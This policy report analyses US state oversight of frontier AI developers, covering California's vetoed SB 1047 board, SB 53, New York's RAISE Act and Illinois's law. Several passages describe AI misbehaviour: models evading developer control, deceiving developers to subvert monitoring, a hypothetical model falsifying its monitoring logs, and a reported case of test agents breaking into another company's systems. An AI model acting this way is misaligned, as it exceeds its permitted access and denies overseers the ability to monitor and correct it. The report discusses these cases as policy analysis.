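# State oversight boards for frontier AI models: design, powers and effects on trust

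## What state oversight of frontier AI covers and why states took it up

State oversight of frontier AI means US state governments supervising the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law to do this since September 2025, and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar ones. The three laws address disaster-scale accidents and misuse, and leave most of what an AI company does to other laws. They differ more in who supervises the companies than in what they cover. California gave the work to existing agencies, a year after its governor vetoed a bill that would have created a dedicated board. New York set up an office inside its financial regulator.

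### The models, the developers and the harms

The models in question are foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on broad data to produce general output, so that people can adapt them to many tasks. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a copy of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in a public archive of AI legislation, defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A high-end AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so one chip would need some 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand chips would need about four months. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the original run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

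The threshold uses computing as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when no one yet knows what the model will be able to do. Nothing about a model changes at that particular number. State legislators took the idea from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate models that fall below it. California's legislators wrote into their act that smaller models might one day pose the same risks, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

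A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers the California law is aimed at. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The law applies to every company that meets the computing test, but those that also meet the revenue test have more duties. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Large frontier developers must also publish a full safety plan and send the state summaries of their risk assessments.

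The revenue test can miss a laboratory that spends billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells much. AB 1, a California bill of December 2026, would measure spending instead. The threshold would be more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

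New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, uses the same definitions almost word for word, as the text of the amendment in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows. In both states a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

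- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The casualty and damage figures apply to every item on that list. A model that escapes its developer's control meets the definition only if harm on that scale was a foreseeable result.

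The legal definition of catastrophic risk expressly excludes risk from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model. A chatbot that repeats a published chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the definition. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, presumably including military use, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. Neither state counts a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

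The single-incident requirement probably excludes more than all of these. Biased hiring decisions, lost jobs and bad medical advice to thousands of separate users could each do great damage without being a single incident. CSIS found that European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and that they apply to more models and more kinds of harm than any current US state law.

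The main duty based on these definitions is that a large developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its documented technical and organizational protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. In it, the developer must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models used only inside the company. The company chooses the content of these protocols. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a "light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for these plans.

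### Why the states acted

A state's authority over frontier AI companies comes from its police power, the general authority to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of its residents. The US Constitution gives Congress a list of specific powers and leaves this general authority to the states, which also use it to license doctors and inspect restaurants. A state can apply its law to a company headquartered elsewhere if the company does business in the state. New York's RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, a test that a model open to the public over the internet will nearly always meet. A valid federal statute can preempt, or displace, state law, and courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

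California has more direct power over AI developers because many of them are based there. State legislators wrote to congressional leaders that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, 2025). New York and Illinois rely more on the size of their markets. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three states' largely harmonized laws work as a national standard because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

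States can oversee frontier AI developers because Congress has passed no general safety law for them, and no federal statute requires them to have a safety plan or report accidents. The federal arrangements that CSIS describes are mostly voluntary. Five companies have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluate models before release, and a White House order of June 2026 set up a framework under which companies may give the government early access. The federal government does have other binding tools, and that month it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

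State politicians give this gap as their reason for acting. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). California state senator Jerry McNerney made nearly the same argument for a bill on private safety assessments, calling Washington "unable or unwilling" to act (MLex, 2026). In the findings of SB 53, legislators gave more specific reasons for making an existing industry practice compulsory. They wrote that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, and that public authorities needed prompt notice of incidents in order to respond.

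Events in 2026 strengthened the case for some supervision beyond disclosure. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over it. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports the claim that OpenAI did not adequately secure and monitor its models. Yet the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether SB 53 required a developer to report that attack or any other incident of the past year. Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from the companies' voluntary accounts.

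Opponents generally don't deny the gap but object that the wrong government is filling it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, calls on Congress in *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* to protect interstate commerce, and warns of developers having to satisfy many different sets of rules. For frontier models, the record so far does not support that warning. New York first passed a bill quite unlike California's but rewrote it within months to match, which Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call a remarkably rapid convergence. Some differences remain, such as a 72-hour deadline for incident reports in New York and a 15-day deadline in California, but a company can meet both by meeting the stricter one. The objection about who should decide is harder to answer. If three state laws work as a national standard, people in the other 47 states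 live under rules that their representatives had no part in writing. Only federal legislation can fix that, because harmonizing the state rules still gives those representatives no part in writing them.

### Five functions and four forms

In this report, an *oversight body* is any state board, commission, office or agency responsible for supervising frontier developers. A law can give such a body one or more of five functions.

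*Setting rules* means deciding what developers must do, or which developers must do it. Legislatures keep most of this power but can delegate part of it. One example is a late draft of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database, the draft would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, subject to a board's approval. *Advising lawmakers* is a weaker power over the same subject. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can enact it.

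The enacted laws provide most fully for *receiving information*. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, runs the channels through which developers report incidents and submit confidential summaries of their risk assessments. An agency can collect such reports for years without *checking* them, meaning finding out whether they are true and complete. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this complaint about California's law. It predicted that enforcement would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The group had a motive to stress the weakness because it was arguing for a stronger federal law, but the statute largely supports its complaint. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but developers decide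 whether to use outside evaluators. Illinois went further and required large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

*Enforcing* covers penalties and orders. In New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Orders apply to the model itself. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency.

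Who should hold these functions is a separate choice, and states have considered four forms.

An independent board consists of appointed members who make decisions together and deal only with AI. California's SB 1047 would have created one, the Board of Frontier Models. As late as July 2026, another California bill, SB 813, proposed an AI Standards and Safety Commission (analyzed in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). New York instead put its Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT) inside an existing regulator, the Department of Financial Services, and DIGIT reports to the department's head.

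SB 53 divides duties among existing agencies. The Office of Emergency Services takes the reports, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions and the attorney general enforces the law, so no single official is responsible for all of it. Under the remaining form, certified private verifiers, the state approves outside organizations to assess AI systems instead of examining the systems itself. California adopted this form in September 2026, when SB 813, a measure on independent verification organizations, became law, according to the bill record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Verifiers still need a public authority to certify them and decide what to do with their findings, so California now combines private verifiers with duties divided among agencies.

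### From SB 1047 to the bills of December 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and SB 53 was intended to put the group's report into law. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's note, calls SB 1047 the stricter version of SB 53. According to CSIS, the most burdensome state proposals up to June 2026 tended to fail, while those close to what companies already did tended to pass. The California bills of December 2026 run against that pattern. They include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

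| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | CSIS |
| June 2025 | California's expert group publishes its report on frontier AI policy | CSIS |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Botero and Zweifel-Keegan |
| December 2025 | A White House order creates a task force to challenge state AI laws | CSIS |
| December 19, 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act, on condition of an amendment | Botero and Zweifel-Keegan |
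| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Goodwin |
| March 2026 | New York enacts the amendment, bringing the RAISE Act close to SB 53 | Botero and Zweifel-Keegan |
| July 6, 2026 | Governor Pritzker signs the Illinois law, SB 315 | Morrison Foerster |
| September 9, 2026 | SB 813, on independent verification organizations, becomes law in California | CalMatters |
| December 7, 2026 | California legislators introduce AB 1 and SB 27, a bill to pace AI development | Newsweek |

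The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers in Illinois have another year before they must publish a framework and undergo audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

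## California's vetoed Board of Frontier Models

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) passed both houses at the end of August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, so the Board of Frontier Models it would have created was never formed. Legislators had removed most of the body's functions before the bill passed. The first draft allowed it to receive and review reports and charge fees, while the final version only allowed it to approve or reject rules written by another agency.

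### How the drafts changed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, would have set up a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology, but no board. Developers would have reported safety incidents to the Division and certified each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the law. The Division would have published anonymized incident reports and a summary of the certifications. It would also have accredited private parties to certify developers, advised the attorney general on possible violations and charged fees to cover its costs. It would have set up confidential forums where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law.

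The Division's guidance would have been nearly as binding as law. The bill applied to a *covered model*, which at that stage meant one trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to "implement all covered guidance", including whatever the Division issued. A developer was exempt only if it first determined that it could reasonably rule out any hazardous capability in the model.

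The Assembly's privacy committee rewrote these provisions in June. It abolished the exemption, which the California Chamber of Commerce had called a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It weakened the duty to implement guidance into a duty to consider it. It also gave the Division new powers. From 2027 the Division would revise the computing thresholds every year, and from 2028 no developer could release a covered model without a certificate from an auditor the Division had accredited.

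The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) added the board because the Division would now determine both which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. The committee hoped that a five-member board, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community (developers who publish their models for anyone to download and modify), would keep the Division's work fair and unbiased. It also moved the Division out of the Department of Technology and into the Government Operations Agency, which contains the department. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) had described the department's main job as managing the state government's own information technology, which is poor preparation for judging the dangers of AI models.

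Two weeks later, the California Legislature's text of July 3 dropped the accreditation power. Each developer would have hired its own auditor, and the Division would only have published guidance on good auditing. Developers would no longer have needed a certificate before release. The committee had insisted that the bill created no licensing regime, which may explain the change, since such a certificate works much like a license.

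In a letter of July 23 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to eliminate the Division. The company argued that the new agency would have to set standards without firsthand experience of developing frontier models, in a field that had no established best practices. It also warned that the Division might follow a political agenda. The committee cut the Division in August. Wiener presented this as a simplification, since the attorney general had always been the bill's enforcer and the Government Operations Agency could take over some of the Division's work. The board stayed in the bill and grew from five members to nine. Wiener had promised the privacy committee in June to add detail to the board's structure, and three of the new seats were for specialists in the dangers that the bill addressed.

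The table compares the first draft, the June version and the enrolled bill, the text that both houses passed and sent to the governor.

| | February 2024 | June 2024 | Enrolled bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Division in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | Nine-member board in the Government Operations Agency, no Division |
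| Who can change the computing thresholds | The legislature | The Division | The agency, with the board's approval |
| Who receives compliance statements and incident reports | The Division | The Division | The attorney general |
| Auditors | The Division accredits them | The Division accredits them; developers need a certificate from 2028 | Developers choose their own; annual audits from 2026 |
| Fees on developers | Yes | Yes | No |

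The August change would have left the board poorly informed. Developers would have sent the attorney general their compliance statements, notice of each safety incident within 72 hours and, on request, unredacted safety protocols and audit reports. No clause required the attorney general to share any of this with the board or the agency, so both could count only on the redacted versions that developers had to publish. Yet the first factor that the agency had to consider in setting a threshold was how much computing power had gone into models "identified as being reasonably likely" to cause critical harm, which the bill defined as mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. The attorney general would have held much of the evidence about which models were likely to cause such harm.

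### Who would have sat on the board

| Seats | Appointed by |
|---|---|
| One member of the open-source community | Governor |
| One member of the AI industry | Governor |
| One expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor |
| One expert in AI safety | Governor |
| One expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor |
| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
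| Two members with no required background | Senate Rules Committee |

The Senate had to confirm the governor's five appointees. All nine members had to be "free of direct and indirect external influence" and could not seek or take instructions from anyone. They could not hold a job incompatible with their duties or, during their term, have a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. Nobody could serve for more than eight consecutive years.

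These protections were weakened by another rule, under which members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. The governor could therefore have dismissed five of the nine without giving a reason. Five votes would have been a simple majority, although the bill set no voting rule. The governor could also have appointed and dismissed the board's executive officer, and the Government Operations Agency, which would have drafted the rules, is part of the governor's administration. A governor who wanted a particular threshold could have told the agency to write it and then replaced any of the five members who objected. The bill forbade members to take instructions, but it did not stop the governor from firing them for refusing. The need for Senate confirmation might have slowed the replacements, but the eight-year limit on service would not have protected members, because it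 set no minimum term.

Fixed, staggered terms with removal only for misconduct would have fitted the bill's strict independence rule much better than letting an elected official remove members at will. Removal at will would, however, have shown voters which official to blame for the board's mistakes. It would also have helped address Anthropic's complaint that the Division would have wide latitude and might misuse it, since a governor can correct a board that goes wrong only if the members are removable.

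The ban on financial interests would have affected the industry seat most. It would have ruled out anyone who drew a salary from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic or held shares in them, though former employees could have served if they had sold any shares. Other candidates, such as founders of smaller AI companies and engineers at businesses that use the models, would have known less about current work at the frontier. But a serving employee of a large developer would have voted on whether the law covered that developer's next model, and avoiding that conflict seems worth the loss of some expertise.

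The bill did not define "financial interest", so the board would soon have had to decide what the term covered. A retirement fund that holds Google's shares might count. A company's grant to a university laboratory might too, which could have made the two academic seats hard to fill. The ban also ended with the member's term, so the bill would not have stopped a member from joining a frontier developer the day after leaving the board.

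### One annual update of the threshold

The board would mainly have approved changes to two computing thresholds. The first, 10^26 operations, would have made a new model a covered model. The second, 3 × 10^25 operations, applied to *fine-tuning*, or further training of an existing model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least that many operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it.

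The privacy committee had good reasons for wanting these thresholds to be adjustable. In June 2024 the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill. The committee thought that better data and design might one day make a model of that size dangerous, and that models at the 10^26 threshold might turn out to be harmless and waste officials' time. It was more worried about the fine-tuning threshold. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). OpenAI's documentation indicated that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A very small amount of fine-tuning could therefore alter a model while its original developer remained responsible for its safety.

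If tests in 2026 had shown, for example, that some models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could give serious help in making a biological weapon, the Government Operations Agency would have drafted a regulation lowering the main threshold to that figure. The agency would have had to consider comparable federal thresholds and input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The new definition would also have had to reflect the scientific literature and apply to models posing a "significant risk" of critical harm. The July draft had said "greatest risk", so the final wording gave the agency more room to lower the threshold.

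The draft would then have gone to the board. If the board approved it, the new threshold would have taken effect. If the board refused, the agency would have had to try again, because the board could not amend a draft or write its own. The bill set no deadline for the board's decision. If the agency had adopted no regulation by January 1, 2027, the original definition would have remained in force, and in later years the last approved threshold would presumably have stood. Refusal, delay and inaction would therefore all have left the old threshold in place, which in this example would have favored developers by keeping their models at 5 × 10^25 operations outside the law.

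Even an approved rule might have changed little, because the bill covered a new model only if its computing also cost more than $100 million, and neither the agency nor the board could change that figure. If a rented chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million and 5 × 10^25 cost about $69 million. The dangerous models in the example would have fallen below the $100 million minimum, and the new rule would have reached only those trained with more than about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the price of computing then halved, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the law would no longer cover models at its original threshold of 10^26. The bill also raised the minimum each year with inflation.

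The committee presented the fixed cost floor as a guarantee to smaller companies that no regulator could extend the law to them, and it acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the floor if computing became cheap enough. The agency and the board could have raised the threshold as far as the evidence supported, but lowering it could not have brought models below the cost floor under the law.

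The board had the same power to approve or reject two other kinds of document. The first was a set of binding rules for auditors, which the agency had to issue every year to protect the independence and quality of audits. These rules had to be at least consistent with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). Developers had to start hiring auditors in January 2026, but the first rules were not due until January 2027, so auditors might have had only general "best practices" to follow for up to a year. The second was annual guidance on preventing critical harm, which developers had to consider but could decline to follow. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) raised concerns about how the audits and the guidance would interact, because auditors would have checked whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" and the agency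 would have shaped both the audits and the guidance on what that care involved. Anthropic did not expect this to make the guidance compulsory in practice, but found the wording ambiguous enough to be concerned.

### The case for the board and the objections to it

Supporters wanted an outside body because they did not trust companies to restrain themselves. The privacy committee began its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that corporate governance could not overcome them. The letter is a good argument for some kind of public oversight, but it supports the June design better than the enrolled one, in which the board no longer supervised anyone who examined a company's reports.

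A better argument for the final board is that somebody has to update the rules, and a mixed group of experts may do it better than a legislature or a single official. The three specialist seats covered weapons, cyberattacks and AI safety, which correspond to the main harms in the bill. Industry and the open-source community each had one vote, so neither could block a decision alone.

Trade associations objected more to the bill as a whole than to the board. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, objected that the bill regulated AI technology itself instead of its risky uses, and that developers would be liable for misuse they could not foresee. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, predicted that the bill would entrench the largest companies. The committee answered that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, and that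 its risk assessments resembled what the large developers already claimed to do. The cost threshold resolves the concern for small startups, but a well-funded newcomer's first large model would still have had to meet the same requirements as Google's.

Open-source developers objected that the bill required a developer to be able to shut its models down completely, which is impossible once other people have downloaded copies. The committee met this objection by limiting the duty to models and copies that the developer controls. Earlier drafts had also given the open-source community an advisory committee attached to the Division. When the Division was removed in August, the community was left with only its single seat on the board.

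Anthropic made the most pointed objection to the oversight body itself, though the bill would have regulated the company. Instead of the Division, it proposed letting the Government Operations Agency raise the computing and cost thresholds as evidence accumulated, which could only have reduced the number of models the law covered over time. Legislators accepted the choice of agency but let it raise or lower the computing thresholds, and they kept the board as a check on it. Anthropic wrote in August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain.

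House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it described SB 1047 as plagued by "prescriptive technical mandates". That description fits the February draft better than the enrolled bill, which largely let each company decide the details of its safety protocol, as Anthropic had told Newsom at the time.

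### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he mentioned the board once, when summarizing the bill, and none of his reasons for the veto concerned its design. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only law might well be warranted, but he objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate.

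Newsom argued first that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The bill did have this gap, and the board could not have closed it by changing the computing threshold, because models that cost less than $100 million would still have been exempt. But the gap is a reason to widen the law or add another one, and Newsom warned in the same sentence that the bill might curtail innovation, a risk that widening it would presumably increase. He offered no evidence about how the public would have understood the law.

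Newsom weakened this reason further a year later when he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heavier duties for the largest companies. Like SB 1047, it doesn't cover a specialized model trained for a few million dollars. A defender of the veto could reply that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so people are less likely to mistake it for full protection. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a prohibition may well reassure people more than a duty to publish a plan.

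Newsom's second reason was that the bill ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is weaker for the harms in SB 1047 than it would be for a law about hiring or medical software, where the danger depends on the use. A person who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot, and the developer cannot know in advance which conversations will be dangerous. Supporters also disputed that the standards were stringent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

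Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading, and to keep pace with the technology. His concern about evidence was fair for the starting number, which legislators had borrowed from a federal order and which no study had linked to a particular danger. But he did not mention the annual update, which was meant to keep the bill current and which the agency had to base on scientific literature and technical developments. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later cited a passage from the *International AI Safety Report* on this tradeoff. Early measures may turn out to be useless, but a sudden jump in capabilities could leave a government that waited with no time to act. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, also warned against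 waiting, calling the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

The legislature did not override the veto, which would have taken two-thirds of each house. The Senate had passed the final bill 29 to 9, above the 27 votes needed for an override (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The Assembly had passed it 49 to 15, five votes short of the required 54 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*).

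Newsom announced his group of AI experts on the day of the veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). SB 53, the bill that followed from the group's work, did not revive the board. A July 2025 draft let the attorney general redefine "large developer" every year by regulation, but not to include poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier. Legislators had removed that power by September, so only a new statute can now change the threshold.

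## Safety disclosures and incident reports in California and Illinois

SB 53, which California enacted a year after the veto, requires developers to write and publish their own safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state. It creates no oversight board and sets no safety standards for AI models. Illinois copied most of the law in July 2026 and added annual audits. Both laws use the same definition of a reportable incident, which is so narrow that it may not cover any of the AI break-ins companies disclosed in 2026.

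### How "trust but verify" became SB 53

In June 2025, the experts Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which describes its principles as rooted in an ethos of "trust but verify". Companies know far more about their models than any state agency does, so the state trusts them to choose their own safety practices. In exchange, they must disclose those practices and the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that this approach appeals to legislators because they don't yet know which safety rules work. Disclosure gives them evidence for later rules without committing them to bad ones now.

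Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 within weeks of the report. His press release of July 9, 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the new provisions as building on the experts' approach.

SB 53's approach would have left a board with little to do. The Board of Frontier Models would mainly have approved computing thresholds and rules for auditors, but SB 53 sets the threshold in the statute and requires no audits. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides the remaining tasks among three state offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, the attorney general sues violators and receives reports from whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology reviews definitions. When the department reviews a definition, it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company meets it.

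The act provides for one new body, a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium has no oversight role and dissolves when it delivers its plan.

Legislators narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had approved an earlier version 10 to 0. When the bill returned to the committee on September 11, 2025, it contained many concessions to opponents. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists them, and the table gives the main ones.

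| Subject | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Power to adjust which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature only, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Incidents that cause no actual harm | Reportable in more categories | Reportable only if a model deceives its developer |
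| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The bill also lost its coverage of models below the computing threshold and gained a clause that stops cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. The concessions may not have satisfied the industry. The committee still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, although it noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

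At least one change made the bill stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the summer draft set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths. The final law lowered it to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Dropping the audits removed the only regular outside check on whether developers follow their plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The audits would not have begun until 2030, so they could not have helped in the law's first years, but the narrower definition of an incident mattered within months.

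### What happens to an incident report

A *critical safety incident* is any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

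Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report to California before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it to the state until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer's engineers discover that a model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. The developer must first decide whether the event must be reported. The falsified logs are clearly deceptive, but the act doesn't define how much extra catastrophic risk is "material" or how to measure it. If the developer decides that the risk has not materially increased, it files nothing, and the state has no report to review. The attorney general could sue a large developer for failing to report, but would first have to learn of the event from another source. Smaller frontier developers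 have the same duty to report, but the act's civil penalty applies only to large ones.

If the event does qualify, the developer has 15 days from discovering it, so its report is due on March 16. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. This rule gives limited early warning because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm by definition. It will mostly help the authorities contain an emergency that has already hurt someone.

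The report can be very short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The act does not require the developer to identify the cause or describe a remedy. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Fifteen days may be too little time to find out why a model falsified its logs, so the state's only account could be one the developer wrote before it understood the problem.

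The Office of Emergency Services must review the report, and it may also review reports that members of the public submit through the same channel. The act does not define what a review involves or give the office specific power to demand logs, inspect a model or question staff. The office may send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. It has no duty to send the report to the attorney general, the only official who can act on a violation. SB 1047 had the opposite problem, since the attorney general would have held reports that the board needed.

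California exempts incident reports from its Public Records Act. Legislators reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a report secret while the weakness it describes can still be exploited. But the exemption has no end date, so another developer whose models have the same flaw may never learn of the report.

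From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information on the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult with so few companies. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, found that in January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that only OpenAI was known to be a large one. More companies have probably crossed the threshold since, but with only a handful of developers, a reader could still guess whose model had, for example, falsified its logs. The office may therefore have to describe incidents so generally that other developers can learn little from them.

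### Internal-use summaries and whistleblowers

Developers often use a model inside the company for weeks or months before they release it, for example to write code or run experiments. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Their published safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

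These summaries are the state's best chance of learning about a danger before it causes harm, because they do not depend on an incident. They are also the hardest part of the law for outsiders to judge. The developer sends the state a summary but keeps the assessment itself. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summary, and the annual report on incidents does not have to mention it. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be candid, but it also keeps the public from knowing whether the summaries are useful or whether officials act on them.

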